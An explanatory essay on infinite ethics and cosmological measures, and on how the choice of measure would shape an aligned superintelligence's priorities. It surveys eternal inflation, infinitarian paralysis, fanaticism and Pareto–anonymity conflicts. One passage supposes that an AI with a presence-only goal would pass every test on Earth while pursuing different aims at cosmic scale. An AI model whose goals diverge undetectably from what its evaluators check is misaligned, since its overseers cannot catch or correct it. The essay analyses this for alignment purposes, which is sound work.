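# How the choice of a cosmological measure would change a superintelligence's priorities

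## Why an infinite universe is a problem for an AI that tries to do good

In cosmology, a measure is a rule that gives weights to regions, events or moments of experience in a universe that may contain infinitely many of them. Physicists need such a rule to get probabilities out of theories in which everything possible happens infinitely often. Ethics has a similar problem if the value of a world is the sum of the good and bad in it, because the sum gives no usable answer when there is an infinite amount of both. This matters in practice for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and especially for an aligned one, which pursues what its makers or humanity would want on reflection.

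Suppose an aligned superintelligence controls a large but limited stock of matter and energy. It can use the stock to help people alive now, to settle distant galaxies before the expansion of space carries them out of reach, or to sustain a very long future by storing the energy and drawing on it slowly. In a finite world, it could estimate the good and bad that would follow from each plan and choose the plan with the best balance, though the comparison would be hard. In an infinite world that already holds infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones, none of these plans changes either total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis. To choose a plan, the AI needs a way to weigh a life on Earth today against a life a trillion years from now, and different ways may favour different plans.

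### How inflation makes infinitely many universes

Inflation is a very short period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Cosmologists widely accept it because it explains why the visible universe is so uniform and nearly flat. In the usual account, a "false vacuum", a high-energy state with repulsive gravity, drives the expansion. This state is unstable, and inflation stops in any region where it decays. The later inhabitants of that region will call this event their big bang.

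Eternal inflation is the theory that this decay never finishes everywhere. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the physicist Guth compares the false vacuum to a radioactive substance, of which some always remains. But the false vacuum also expands, and in any successful model it expands much faster than it decays. In Guth's illustration, a stretch of false vacuum triples in length while a third of it decays. That leaves two stretches, each as long as the original. After the next round there are four, then eight. Each round also adds regions where inflation has ended, first one, then two, then four. Guth calls these regions pocket universes, and we live in one of them.

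In models without a long-lived false vacuum, the field that drives inflation rolls steadily down a hill of potential energy, and inflation ends at the bottom. Guth argues that inflation can still go on forever. In one natural unit of time, a region grows about twentyfold in volume and splits into about twenty independent regions. Quantum fluctuations occasionally push the field back up the hill. If this happens in more than one in twenty regions, there are more regions high on the hill at the end of that time than at the beginning.

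Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025) turn this into an exact condition in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*. They count time in e-folds, *N*, each of which stretches every length by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, so volume grows as e^(3*N*). The fraction of space still inflating shrinks as e^(−λ*N*), where λ depends on the shape of the hill. The volume still inflating is therefore proportional to e^((3−λ)*N*). Inflation is eternal if this volume does not shrink toward zero, which is the case when λ is 3 or less.

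Each pocket universe is also infinite on the inside, even though it begins as a small patch. Inflation keeps ending along the edge of the pocket forever. As Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, people inside count time from the local end of inflation, so they regard all those endings as one moment, and space at that moment is infinite. By an outside clock, however, the volume of the whole can be finite at every instant.

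### Why every possible history would happen

This leads to a strange conclusion, which Garriga and Vilenkin first drew from inflation in *Many worlds in one*. They ask how many different histories could unfold in a region the size of the observable universe, from the time the universe became transparent until today.

In classical physics the answer is infinitely many, because two histories can differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too much alike interfere with each other and do not count as separate alternatives. So one can cut the region's spacetime into cells and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is then a list that gives the right bin for every cell. With *N*_c cells and *N*_b bins there are *N*_b^(*N*_c) such lists, or

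ln *N*_h ≈ *N*_c ln *N*_b.

With cells as small as the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of space break down, the logarithm of the number of distinct histories is at most about 10^244. Garriga and Vilenkin think this is a gross overestimate, because cells that small would interfere. With atom-sized cells, the exponent falls below 150. The number of distinct histories is then finite, at most roughly 10^(10^150), or a one followed by 10^150 zeros.

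The number of regions is infinite. Quantum mechanics gives a nonzero probability to every history that obeys the exact conservation laws, such as the conservation of energy, and regions far enough apart develop independently. A history with probability *p* should occur about *np* times in *n* regions, and this number grows without limit as *n* increases, however small *p* is. Knobe and colleagues therefore conclude that, with probability 1, every possible history occurs infinitely often.

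In an infinite universe, everything that could happen to you will happen to someone exactly like you, but not necessarily to you. Likewise, infinitely many others share the superintelligence's whole history up to the moment it chooses among the three plans. If it had some chance of choosing each plan, infinitely many of those others adopt each one.

Garriga and Vilenkin call their own argument "far from being a rigorous proof". Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, go further and call the whole scenario highly speculative, because it needs several doubtful assumptions to be true together. They note that infinite space is a conjecture and that many specialists reject the interpretation of quantum mechanics behind the count. They also object that the count leaves out gravity, which allows unlimited densities of energy in black holes and at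 the big bang, and that the number of possible histories might keep growing in an expanding universe.

The doubt about infinite space stands, but some of the other objections are weaker. The one about the big bang seems not to apply, because Garriga and Vilenkin start their histories well after it. The one about expansion is weak because they count histories over a fixed stretch of time in a region of fixed size. The one about black holes is harder to dismiss. Garriga and Vilenkin put all extreme densities into a single bin, on the grounds that no observer could tell them apart. They also argue separately from a conjectured limit on how much entropy fits into a finite region, which would make the number of quantum states finite without any bins.

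The problem arises for the AI whenever there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, even if no two lives are alike. This happens if space is infinite and the chance of life does not fall toward zero from one region to the next.

### How strong the evidence is in 2026

Inflation itself is well supported by observation. The simplest models predict that the ripples in the early universe had almost, but not exactly, the same strength at every scale. The spectral index measures how strength varies with scale, and would be 1 if the strengths were equal. In *Inflation at the End of 2025*, Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025) combine the main measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and get 0.9682 ± 0.0032. They report that, within the standard cosmological model, such measurements rule out a value of exactly 1 at more than ten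 standard deviations.

However, inflation also predicts gravitational waves from the same period, and nobody has detected them. It is also unclear which version of inflation is right. When Balkenhol and colleagues add data from a large galaxy survey, the spectral index rises to 0.9728, and Starobinsky's model, a long-time favourite, is 3.9 standard deviations from the data. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the data require the higher value. The Simons Observatory in Chile, which looks for traces of inflation in the oldest light, is now fully online, according to UT Austin College of Natural Sciences' *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth* (November 2026).

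The case that inflation is *eternal* is mostly theoretical. Guth considers the argument unassailable for models with a false vacuum and somewhat less rigorous for models in which the field just rolls. The one hint from observation is a spectral index below 1, which means that the ripples get stronger at larger scales. Tomberg and Dimopoulos point out that if nothing stops this growth, inflation is eternal at large enough scales, but that extrapolates far beyond anything a telescope can see. Stephen Hawking and Thomas Hertog dissented in 2018, proposing a theory in which the universe that comes out of eternal inflation is finite.

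In the simplest models, as *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* explains, space is finite if its curvature is positive and infinite if it is flat or negatively curved. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) puts the curvature parameter, which is zero for flat space, at 0.0021 ± 0.0011. That is consistent with flat space but leans slightly towards the negatively curved, infinite case. Better measurements cannot settle whether space is infinite. Adler argues in *The Nearly Flat Universe* that no observation could distinguish, even in principle, a perfectly flat universe from one that is close enough to flat, and a nearly flat universe can be finite.

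Even perfectly flat space might be finite. *On the subtleties of statistical isotropy in cosmic topology* (2026) studies the simplest example, a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so that a traveller who leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. Searches for such shapes have found nothing definite, but Copi stresses in *The Topology of the Universe* (2026) that these searches exclude only some of the possibilities. According to *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012), the cosmologist George Ellis and his collaborators object to the infinite on principle, holding that no physical quantity can be truly infinite.

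An infinite universe is a serious possibility supported by respectable physics, and it will probably never be more certain than that. But a superintelligence that gives even a 10% chance to an infinite world faces the same problem as if it were certain, because its *expected* totals of good and bad are also infinite.

### What share of the numbers are even?

In an infinite world, the fraction of lives that go well may have no definite value, so an AI can't avoid the problem with totals just by trying to raise that fraction instead. The same difficulty arises with fractions of the whole numbers.

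Most people would say that half of all whole numbers are even. If one counts in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops after more and more numbers, the share of even ones does approach 1/2. Guth suggests another order, with two odd numbers before each even one:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

If we list two odd numbers before each even one, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/3. With nine odd numbers before each even one, the share would approach 1/10, and with longer and longer runs of odd numbers it would approach zero. These shares differ only because we count the same numbers in a different order.

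Unlike numbers, pocket universes have no customary order. Sorting them by when they form doesn't provide one, because any two of them are too far apart for a signal to pass from the birth of one to the birth of the other, and relativity then allows some observers to find that the first formed earlier and others to find the reverse. One can pick a definition of time and stop the count at a certain date, but Guth notes that different definitions give different results.

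A measure fixes a procedure for assigning weights. The procedure is to draw a boundary, called a cutoff, around a finite part of the universe, work out the shares inside it, and then move the boundary outward without limit. If the shares approach fixed values, those values are the weights. "Stop after the first *N* numbers" is a cutoff, and it yields a different measure for each order of the numbers.

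Sometimes one cutoff looks more natural than its rivals. Knobe and colleagues describe how to find the share of planets with life inside a single pocket universe by calculating the share within a sphere and letting the sphere grow. The result is the same wherever the sphere is centred. This works well for planets at one stage of cosmic history, but it gives no way to compare different pocket universes, or to compare people alive today with people in the very distant future. The superintelligence has to compare people across time to decide whether to store its energy.

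### What exists, what to expect and what to care about

An infinite universe raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what exists in it, what an observer should expect to see, and what an agent should care about.

Weights make no difference to what exists. If every possible history occurs, then it occurs under every measure.

Physicists began looking for measures because they needed them to work out what we should expect to observe. Tegmark (2012) explains in *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* that a theory is in serious trouble if we observe something to which it gave a probability of less than one in a million. But if everything happens infinitely often, a theory can't give any observation a low probability without a measure. Paul Steinhardt, who discovered the first example of eternal inflation, later turned against the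 theory for a similar reason, arguing that a theory in which anything can happen predicts nothing.

Tomberg and Dimopoulos provide a good example of how the choice of measure can affect a conclusion. They examine a family of models meant to explain black holes from the early universe, and find that the typical region in these models looks nothing like the smooth universe we see. That counts heavily against the models if "typical" means typical by volume, and they acknowledge that their verdict depends on this weighting.

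Physicists built their measures only to work out what we should expect to observe, and they judge a measure by whether its predictions fit. Nobody designed the weights in these measures to represent how much a life matters. In a finite world, counting each person once works for both prediction and ethics. If a tenth of all people are in pain, then a randomly chosen person has a one-in-ten chance of being in pain, and a tenth of all people need help. In an infinite world, counting each person once does not define what share of people are in pain, so the AI has to bring in weights. If it uses the physicists' weights, it may count two equally painful lives very differently because of when or where they occur.

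## Why adding up good and bad fails in an infinite world

On the additive view, the value of a world is the sum of the values in its places, lives or moments. Most people reason this way when they compare two rescue plans by counting the lives each would save. This method fails in an infinite world, and philosophers have tried to repair it, in some cases without using a cosmological measure. If those repairs were good enough, a superintelligence could ignore cosmological measures, so it matters how many cases the repairs cover.

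### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, derives the breakdown from premises that look harmless one at a time:

1. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, and an act is right or wrong according to how it changes that value.
2. The world contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones. More exactly, for some fixed amount ε, infinitely many things have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or less.
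3. Any act adds or removes only a finite amount of good or bad.
4. Adding a finite quantity to an infinite one, or taking it away, leaves the infinite quantity as it was.

The fixed amount ε is needed because infinitely many values can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1.

It follows that no act changes the total amount of good or of bad. The net value, infinite good minus infinite bad, is undefined. Ending a famine is then morally no better than causing one, and Bostrom thinks any theory with this consequence must be changed or abandoned.

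The problem also affects moral views other than utilitarianism. An act with finite effects also leaves unchanged the average welfare of infinitely many people, and any total that gives extra weight to the worst off. Many people believe in special duties to family or in rules against killing, but think that we should otherwise do as much good as we can. In an infinite world, they can no longer use that last principle to choose between acts.

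One could reject premise 4 and use the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that become larger when 1 is added. Bostrom tries representing a world by its running totals, so that a row of people with welfare 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 2, 3, …. Raising the first person to 2 gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is a larger number, as it should be. However, this requires putting people in an order, and even with a fixed order, some worlds have no definite rank. If the values are 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, the running totals cycle through 1, −1 and 0 forever. Whether this world is better than an empty one, worse, or just as good depends on an arbitrary technical choice about which infinite sets of positions count as "almost all" of them. Carlsmith (2022), in the doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority*, objects that this choice corresponds to nothing of plausible ethical relevance.

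### When any chance of infinite good overrides everything else

Another response is to accept that our acts make no difference if the world is infinite, and to choose between them by their expected results in the unlikely case that it is finite. Bostrom turns this into an "extended decision rule". For each act, an agent takes the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtracts the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good. The agent chooses the act with the largest difference. If several acts tie, the agent chooses the one with the best expected result assuming the world is finite.

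This rule ends the paralysis but leads to fanaticism, in which one kind of stake overrides every other consideration. The rule requires an act that is certain to wipe out a million species like ours if the act raises the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% and doesn't also raise the chance of infinite bad. Carlsmith imagines a choice between two buttons in a finite world where everyone is miserable. The blue button is certain to create a giant utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button might create an infinite utopia, but the chance is so small that nobody could write it out with all the matter in the visible universe. An infinite fanatic would press red even if doing so also killed a trillion children.

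Bostrom argues that we can't count on far-fetched possibilities to cancel out. For every god who would reward an act with infinite bliss, we can imagine one who would punish it, but the two would have to cancel exactly, and hunches and vague analogies are very unlikely to balance so perfectly. I expect a superintelligence to be more exposed to this problem than people are, because it could track tiny differences that we round to zero.

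The rule may still lead to ordinary choices in practice. Bostrom suggests that infinite good may be most likely to come from descendants who discover new physics and use it well. In that case the rule favours ending hunger and avoiding war, since both make such descendants more likely. But genocide would then be wrong only for the odd reason that it makes infinite good less likely.

Leaving infinite worlds out of the calculation doesn't help much. Bostrom gives the example of a research council choosing between two physics projects, one exploring a theory on which the world is infinite and the other a theory on which it is finite. The first proposal is slightly stronger, but a council that ignores infinite worlds also ignores every case in which its theory is right, so it funds the weaker one. Ignoring only improbable outcomes also fails, because any cutoff that excluded an infinite universe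 would exclude a meltdown at a particular nuclear reactor, which is far less probable and which nobody wants to ignore. Capping the value of any outcome would limit the fanaticism but create other problems.

### Infinitely many houses

Even without any uncertainty, it is hard to say which of two infinite worlds is better. An endless street where every house holds three happy people and one unhappy person seems clearly better than one where every house holds one happy person and three unhappy people. Yet the same people, each exactly as happy as before, could turn one street into the other by moving house.

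Number the happy people h1, h2, h3, … and the unhappy people u1, u2, u3, …, and let them move as follows:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | h1, h2, h3, u1 | h4, h5, h6, u2 | h7, h8, h9, u3 | … |
| After | h1, u1, u2, u3 | h2, u4, u5, u6 | h3, u7, u8, u9 | … |

Everyone still has a home, nobody new has arrived, and each person is as happy as before, but now three out of four people in every house are unhappy. Like the share of even numbers, "three quarters are happy" describes how the people are arranged, not how many there are of each kind.

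If it makes no difference who lives where, the two streets are equally good. The underlying principle is anonymity. As Carlsmith states it, two worlds are equally good if we can pair each person in one with exactly one person in the other, so that both members of every pair have the same welfare.

Suppose we cure two of the unhappy people in each house on the mostly unhappy street, and nobody moves. The result is better for infinitely many people and worse for no one, so by the Pareto principle it is better overall. But we can also pair the first happy person before the cure with the first happy person after it, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same for the unhappy. Everyone then has a partner with the same welfare, so by anonymity the street is no better than before.

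The two principles can clash badly in an infinite world, but never in a finite one, where no such pairing exists once somebody has gained and nobody has lost. Carlsmith gives the example of one person for every whole number, positive and negative, with that number as their welfare. If everyone gains one unit, each person has the welfare that their neighbour had before, so anonymity implies that the world is no better. It also implies that the world would be no worse if everyone lost a million units.

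Carlsmith would give up anonymity. If infinitely many people are suffering, anonymity implies that it doesn't matter whether infinitely many more suffer too, which is very hard to accept. But giving it up also creates a problem. If everyone in the world with one person per whole number were replaced by strangers at the same levels of welfare, the strangers' world would seem exactly as good as the original world both before and after the extra unit. Someone who keeps Pareto has to deny at least one of these two equalities.

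### What no ranking can do

The clash between Pareto and anonymity is the simplest impossibility result. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, proves a stronger one, which doesn't assume anonymity. No ranking of infinite worlds can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them and none are worse off, then that world is better.
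- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Qualitativeness:** if A is at least as good as B, the same holds for any pair of worlds that is exactly like A and B except for which individuals live there.
- **The Permutation Principle:** we can exchange the individuals in a pair of worlds and get another possible pair with all the same qualitative features.
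- **Completeness:** of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other.

The streets illustrate this kind of argument. Let A be a mostly happy street and B a mostly unhappy one, with entirely different people, and suppose that A is at least as good as B. Let A\* be exactly like A except that B's people live there, and let B\* be exactly like B except that A's people live there. By qualitativeness, A\* is at least as good as B\*.

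We can choose who gets which place in A\* and B\*. B\* has infinitely many happy places, enough for all of A's happy people and one of A's unhappy people. The other unhappy people can fill the unhappy places, so B\* is better than A by Pareto. In the same way, A\* has enough unhappy places for all of B's unhappy people and one of B's happy people, so B is better than A\*. Since A is at least as good as B, B is better than A\*, A\* is at least as good as B\*, and B\* is better than A, A would have to be better than itself by transitivity.

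So A is not at least as good as B, and the same reasoning in the other direction shows that B is not at least as good as A. Askell extends the result to worlds that share some or all of their people. She argues that giving up any of the first four conditions is highly undesirable, which leaves completeness as the one to reject. Most pairs of infinite worlds are then incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

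If a cosmological measure ranks the mostly happy street above the mostly unhappy one, and satisfies transitivity, qualitativeness and the Permutation Principle, it must violate Pareto in some cases. An AI that uses such a measure will sometimes prefer a world that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

### Comparing only what differs

Fortunately, many choices don't require a ranking of all infinite worlds. If a doctor saves one patient, the rest of the universe is the same either way, and we can leave it out of the comparison. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call the principle Sum of Differences. Let V₁(*l*) be the value at location *l* in one world and V₂(*l*) the value there in another, where a location may be a person, a moment or a place. The first world is better if

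Σ [V₁(*l*) − V₂(*l*)] > 0,

provided that the sum comes out positive, or grows to infinity, in whatever order we add the terms. A location that doesn't exist in one of the worlds counts as zero there. Here is their example:

| | *l*₁ | *l*₂ | *l*₃ | *l*₄ | *l*₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

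Both worlds have an infinite total, but the differences add up to 1, so World 1 is better. The principle also handles the cure on the endless street, because every difference there is positive or zero.

Bostrom considers a similar idea, that we should judge an act only by the changes it causes. One of his two objections is that we would have a duty to do good even when this doesn't make the world as a whole any better, which fits poorly with the idea that ethics is about improving the world. Carlsmith is happy to accept this, since the aim was to help people, not to change the universe's total value. I think most people would agree.

 

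The other, more serious objection is that the expected size of the change may again be undefined if there is any chance that an act affects infinitely many lives.

If we can set that chance aside, comparing differences is enough. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that almost every proposal for ranking infinite worlds implies Sum of Differences for its preferred kind of location, with only three exceptions that they know of. They conclude that when we can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we may reason as if only that part existed. The superintelligence, with its limited matter and energy, could then compare helping people now, settling distant galaxies and storing energy for later by the finitely many lives each plan affects. The choice of measure would make no difference.

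The choice of location, such as days or people, can still matter. Carlsmith discusses an endless line of immortal people who all start out happy. On day 1 the first person becomes unhappy forever, on day 2 the second does, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are unhappy and infinitely many are happy. But each person is happy for a finite time and then unhappy for eternity. In the reverse case, everyone starts out unhappy and becomes happy forever in turn. The first world is better on every day, but the reverse is better for every person. Carlsmith prefers the reverse because people matter more fundamentally than days. A count that stops at a certain date, however late, would favour the first world.

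Risk brings a further difficulty. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) describes a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. In one gamble that illustrates this, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, person *n* gains 5 × 3^*n* units of welfare and person *n* + 1 loses 6 × 3^*n*. Whatever the result, only two people are affected and the loss exceeds the gain, so the gamble is sure to make things worse. Yet each person's expected gain is positive, at least (3/2)^*k* for person *k*. Everyone after the first person is twice as likely to lose as to gain, but the possible gain is two and a half times the possible loss. The gamble is unrealistic because its stakes grow without limit, but Hong and Russell argue that their paradox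 arises for many theories besides utilitarianism and for many rules of choice besides maximising expected value.

### Summing over expanding regions

When an act makes infinitely many places better and infinitely many worse, the sum of the differences depends on the order in which we add them. Suppose an immortal who has always existed has days worth …, 3, 2, 3, 2, … in one world and …, 4, 0, 4, 0, … in another. Subtracting the second life from the first, day by day, gives …, −1, 2, −1, 2, …. If we add enough of the −1s before each 2, the sum falls without limit. But the first life seems better, because it averages 2.5 a day and the second averages 2.

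The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule for such cases. As Carlsmith explains it, we start with any bounded region and expand it evenly in all directions. If one world's total inside the region eventually stays above the other's by more than some fixed amount, that world is better. In the immortal's case, the first life contains more value over any stretch of four days or more.

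This shows which of two worlds is better but not by how much, so it can't settle whether a small chance of a very good world is worth a sacrifice. Frank Arntzenius therefore suggested first calculating the *expected* value at each location and then comparing the results. A location with an even chance of having value 1 or 3 counts as having value 2. Hayden Wilkinson has developed related ideas.

These rules rank the mostly happy street above the mostly unhappy one, as most of us would, but their rankings depend on where people are. Carlsmith imagines an endless line of utopian planets that never have any contact with each other. Pulling them all an inch closer together would put more utopias into each large region, so under these rules it would be worth creating any finite number of hellish planets to do it, though no one on the utopian planets would notice.

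The expanding-region rules can also violate Pareto. Carlsmith takes an example from Askell that uses islands; this version uses houses. Two worlds contain the same people, in three infinite groups. One group is happy in both worlds, another is unhappy in both, and the third is happy only in the second world. In the first world, each house has three happy residents and one unhappy one. In the second, each house has one happy resident and three unhappy ones. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for no one, but the rules rank the first higher.

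The result can also depend on how the region grows. Suppose a sphere of suffering spreads through an otherwise happy universe. The region fills up with happiness if it grows faster than the sphere and with suffering if it grows more slowly, so the rules give no answer in this case.

Relativity makes it harder to say what "evenly" means. The natural measure of separation in spacetime is the interval, which is zero between any two events on the same ray of light, however far apart they are. The events within a given interval of here and now therefore form a region that extends forever along the paths of light and has infinite volume. To get a finite region, we have to choose a frame of reference, and observers in relative motion will choose differently. The choice doesn't matter much if value is spread uniformly through the world, but it may change the ranking if value is spread unevenly. The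 average motion of matter suggests a natural frame inside one pocket universe, but nothing similar suggests a frame for comparing different pockets.

An expanding region is a cutoff, so these philosophers face the same problem as the cosmologists. Their rules avoid choosing between regions only when every reasonable choice gives the same answer.

### Is our influence finite?

All this would matter little in practice if no one could ever affect more than a finite number of lives. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that we can't, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

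The argument that our choices can make only a finite difference begins with the accelerating expansion of space. Because of it, we can't reach anything more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, even at the speed of light. This holds as long as the ratio of pressure to energy density in the dominant component of the universe stays below −1/3, and the measured value for dark energy is −0.98 ± 0.06. Time is also limited, because protons will probably decay, black holes will evaporate, and eventually only isolated particles will remain. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information, at most about 8.3 × 10^121 bits for the whole reachable universe. So there are finitely many outcomes to choose between, and the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

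Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers are enough even for someone who thinks certain things are infinitely more valuable than others. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas. If you think one human life is worth more than any number of bananas, you can value it at one more banana than that, and in this galaxy you will always choose as if its value were infinite.

They also consider Boltzmann brains, which might form by random fluctuation in infinite numbers after everything else has decayed. Our acts may change which of these brains appear, but not in any way we could predict or control, so they see no reason to take the brains into account. They make one exception, for an act that destroyed space itself, for example by triggering the decay of a false vacuum, because it could prevent all later Boltzmann brains. A superintelligence might be able to do this even if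 we can't, so for it the exception is not obviously negligible.

The argument is weakest on uncertainty. Sandberg and Manheim admit that the infinite expected values return if there is any chance they are wrong. They reply that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince us that the event had happened. That may rule out probabilities like one in 10^(10^122), but doubts about current physics are far larger than that. A thoughtful cosmologist might give a one-in-a-thousand chance that the universe goes through endless cycles, and Bostrom notes that in some universes of that kind we could affect infinitely many places without anything travelling faster than light.

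This could happen if the future is unlimited. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cools, and so think an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite store of energy. Sandberg and Manheim explain that this can't work while expansion accelerates, because the horizon gives off a faint heat that never fades. But if the acceleration ended, storing energy might lead to infinitely many lives, some good and some bad. Suppose infinitely many have value 2 and infinitely many have value −1. The total grows without limit if we add one of each in turn, but falls without limit if we add three bad lives after each good one. The AI therefore can't use Sum of Differences to decide whether to bring about this future or none at all. Adding up the lives in order of time would settle the matter only if the order in which people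 live is morally important.

The expanding-region rules might also run into trouble if it becomes possible to create new universes. These rules compare two worlds place by place, so using them requires knowing which place in one world corresponds to which in the other. Wilkinson answers that any two outcomes of a choice share the same past, and that we can identify later places by their distance from past events. Carlsmith doubts that this works for a new universe whose connection to ours may not fix any such distances. Suppose universes A and B can't be matched up. One option gives a 99% chance of A filled with good lives and a 1% chance of B filled with bad ones. The other gives a 99% chance of A filled with bad lives and a 1% chance of B filled with good ones. The first option looks much better, but Arntzenius's method can't be used to rank it higher, because A and B have no shared places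 at which to calculate an expected value.

### Deciding together with infinitely many copies

Influence may be infinite even if physics is as we think it is. In an infinite universe, any agent has infinitely many near-copies facing nearly the same choice. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who can donate $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. Donating is strong evidence that infinitely many near-copies donate too. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the act we would be most pleased to learn we had chosen, counting everything it indicates about the world. Evaluating the donation this way means counting infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many holidays lost.

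Bostrom uses "YOU", in capitals, to mean all of a person's copies taken together. One person can't change the average welfare in an infinite universe, but YOU may be able to if the copies are spread through it fairly evenly. This could reduce fanaticism, because everyday acts like saving a drowning child would then also have infinite stakes, and these would be far more reliable than any that depend on speculation about gods or new physics.

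Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about, so they will say that each copy saves one life and doesn't cause the others to be saved. Sandberg and Manheim agree, and add that it would be perverse to base ethics on non-causal theories, since supporters of those theories mostly defend them by pointing to their good consequences. This objection is weak, because someone who cares about consequences can consistently hold that the right way to choose is to consider what all the copies will do. Carlsmith also points out that evidential decision theory is respectable enough to deserve some credence, and the argument needs no more than that. The argument is even stronger for a superintelligence, because its exact copies run the same program on the same inputs and cannot choose differently.

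Unless exact copies add no value, the AI then faces infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. In the donation example, the obvious way to order the sum is to pair each life saved with the holiday that paid for it, which makes every pair a clear gain. If we instead group each life with a thousand lost holidays, we still count every life and every holiday, but the total may be negative.

Pairing also gets harder when the copies' circumstances differ in ways they can't see. In infinitely many places the charity is honest and the money saves a life, and in infinitely many others it is a fraud and the family loses its holiday for nothing. To decide whether its policy of donating does more good than harm, the AI has to know what share of its copies are dealing with an honest charity, and it can't work out that share without a measure.

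## When only presence or absence counts

An AI could avoid working out shares by valuing a world according to which kinds of life it contains, ignoring how many lives there are of each kind. If there are only finitely many possible kinds, every world, even an infinite one, would have a definite value. But such an AI would make absurd choices.

Presence-or-absence fanaticism means judging a world only by which things exist in it at least once, or in infinite amount. It is fanatical because the first instance of something new outweighs any number of further instances of something that already exists.

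### Three ways to value a world

Sort all lives into kinds, so that two lives are of the same kind only if they are exactly alike. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of lives of kind *i*, and let *v*ᵢ be the value of one such life, which is negative if the life is bad. On the additive view, the value of a world is

Σ *v*ᵢ*n*ᵢ.

If only presence counts, each kind enters the sum once, however common it is:

Σ *v*ᵢ, taken over the kinds with *n*ᵢ > 0.

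With a measure, the value is

Σ *v*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ,

where *μ*ᵢ is the weight that the measure gives to all lives of kind *i* together, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are just two kinds of life, a happy one worth 10 and a miserable one worth −10. World A has a million happy lives and one miserable life, and World B has the reverse.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 9,999,990 | −9,999,990 |
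| Presence only | 0 | 0 |
| Measure with equal weight for each life | about 10 | about −10 |

The presence formula ranks the two worlds as equally good. The measure gives the average value of a life, so it depends on the proportion of each kind of life. Doubling both populations in World A would double the additive total but leave the average unchanged.

In everyday life, the additive formula and the presence formula agree, because no two human lives on Earth are exactly alike and so every *n*ᵢ is 0 or 1. They give different results only in a world big enough to contain duplicates. An AI could therefore have the presence formula as its goal and behave well in every test on Earth.

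### How an agent can end up with this view

Infinite totals can lead someone who accepts the additive view to presence-or-absence fanaticism. The sum then has only four possible results: a finite number, plus infinity, minus infinity, or no defined value. Saving a billion people doesn't change which of the four applies. Only an act that creates an infinite amount of good or bad where there was none can do so, and Bostrom's extended decision rule picks out such acts. People who reach fanaticism this way still think that amounts matter, but their sums don't reflect finite differences. Better arithmetic can help, for instance by comparing only what differs between two outcomes.

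Others count only presence or absence because they believe that an exact copy of a life adds nothing to the value of the original. On this view, another life adds no value once the universe contains every kind of life, and a large enough finite universe could already do so. Better arithmetic doesn't change this, because the presence formula correctly expresses what these people believe. Some measures don't change it either. If a measure gives each existing kind the same weight, however many lives of that kind there are, the result is just the presence total divided by the number of kinds.

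### An AI that collects rarities

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no source. Suppose the universe has *N* separate regions, and each has an independent chance *p* of containing a certain kind of life. If *p* is small, the chance that no region contains it is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*).

With *N* = 10^30 regions, this gives:

| Chance per region (*p*) | Expected number of regions with this kind (*pN*) | Chance that the kind is absent |
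|---|---|---|
| 10^−20 | 10^10 | a decimal point followed by more than four billion zeros |
| 10^−30 | 1 | about 37% |
| 10^−35 | 0.00001 | about 99.999% |

A kind with *p* = 10^−20 is practically certain to exist, while one with *p* = 10^−35 almost surely does not. The probability that a kind exists shifts from near 1 to near 0 as *p* falls past about 1/*N*.

For an AI that counts only presence, the expected gain from creating a life of kind *i* is *v*ᵢ times the chance that the kind is absent everywhere else. Suppose it can either give ten billion people of common kinds good lives worth 1 each, or create one odd, barely pleasant life worth 0.001, with *p* = 10^−35. On the additive view, the ten billion lives are worth ten trillion times as much as the odd one. But this AI expects to gain practically nothing from them and almost the full 0.001 from the odd life, so it creates the odd life.

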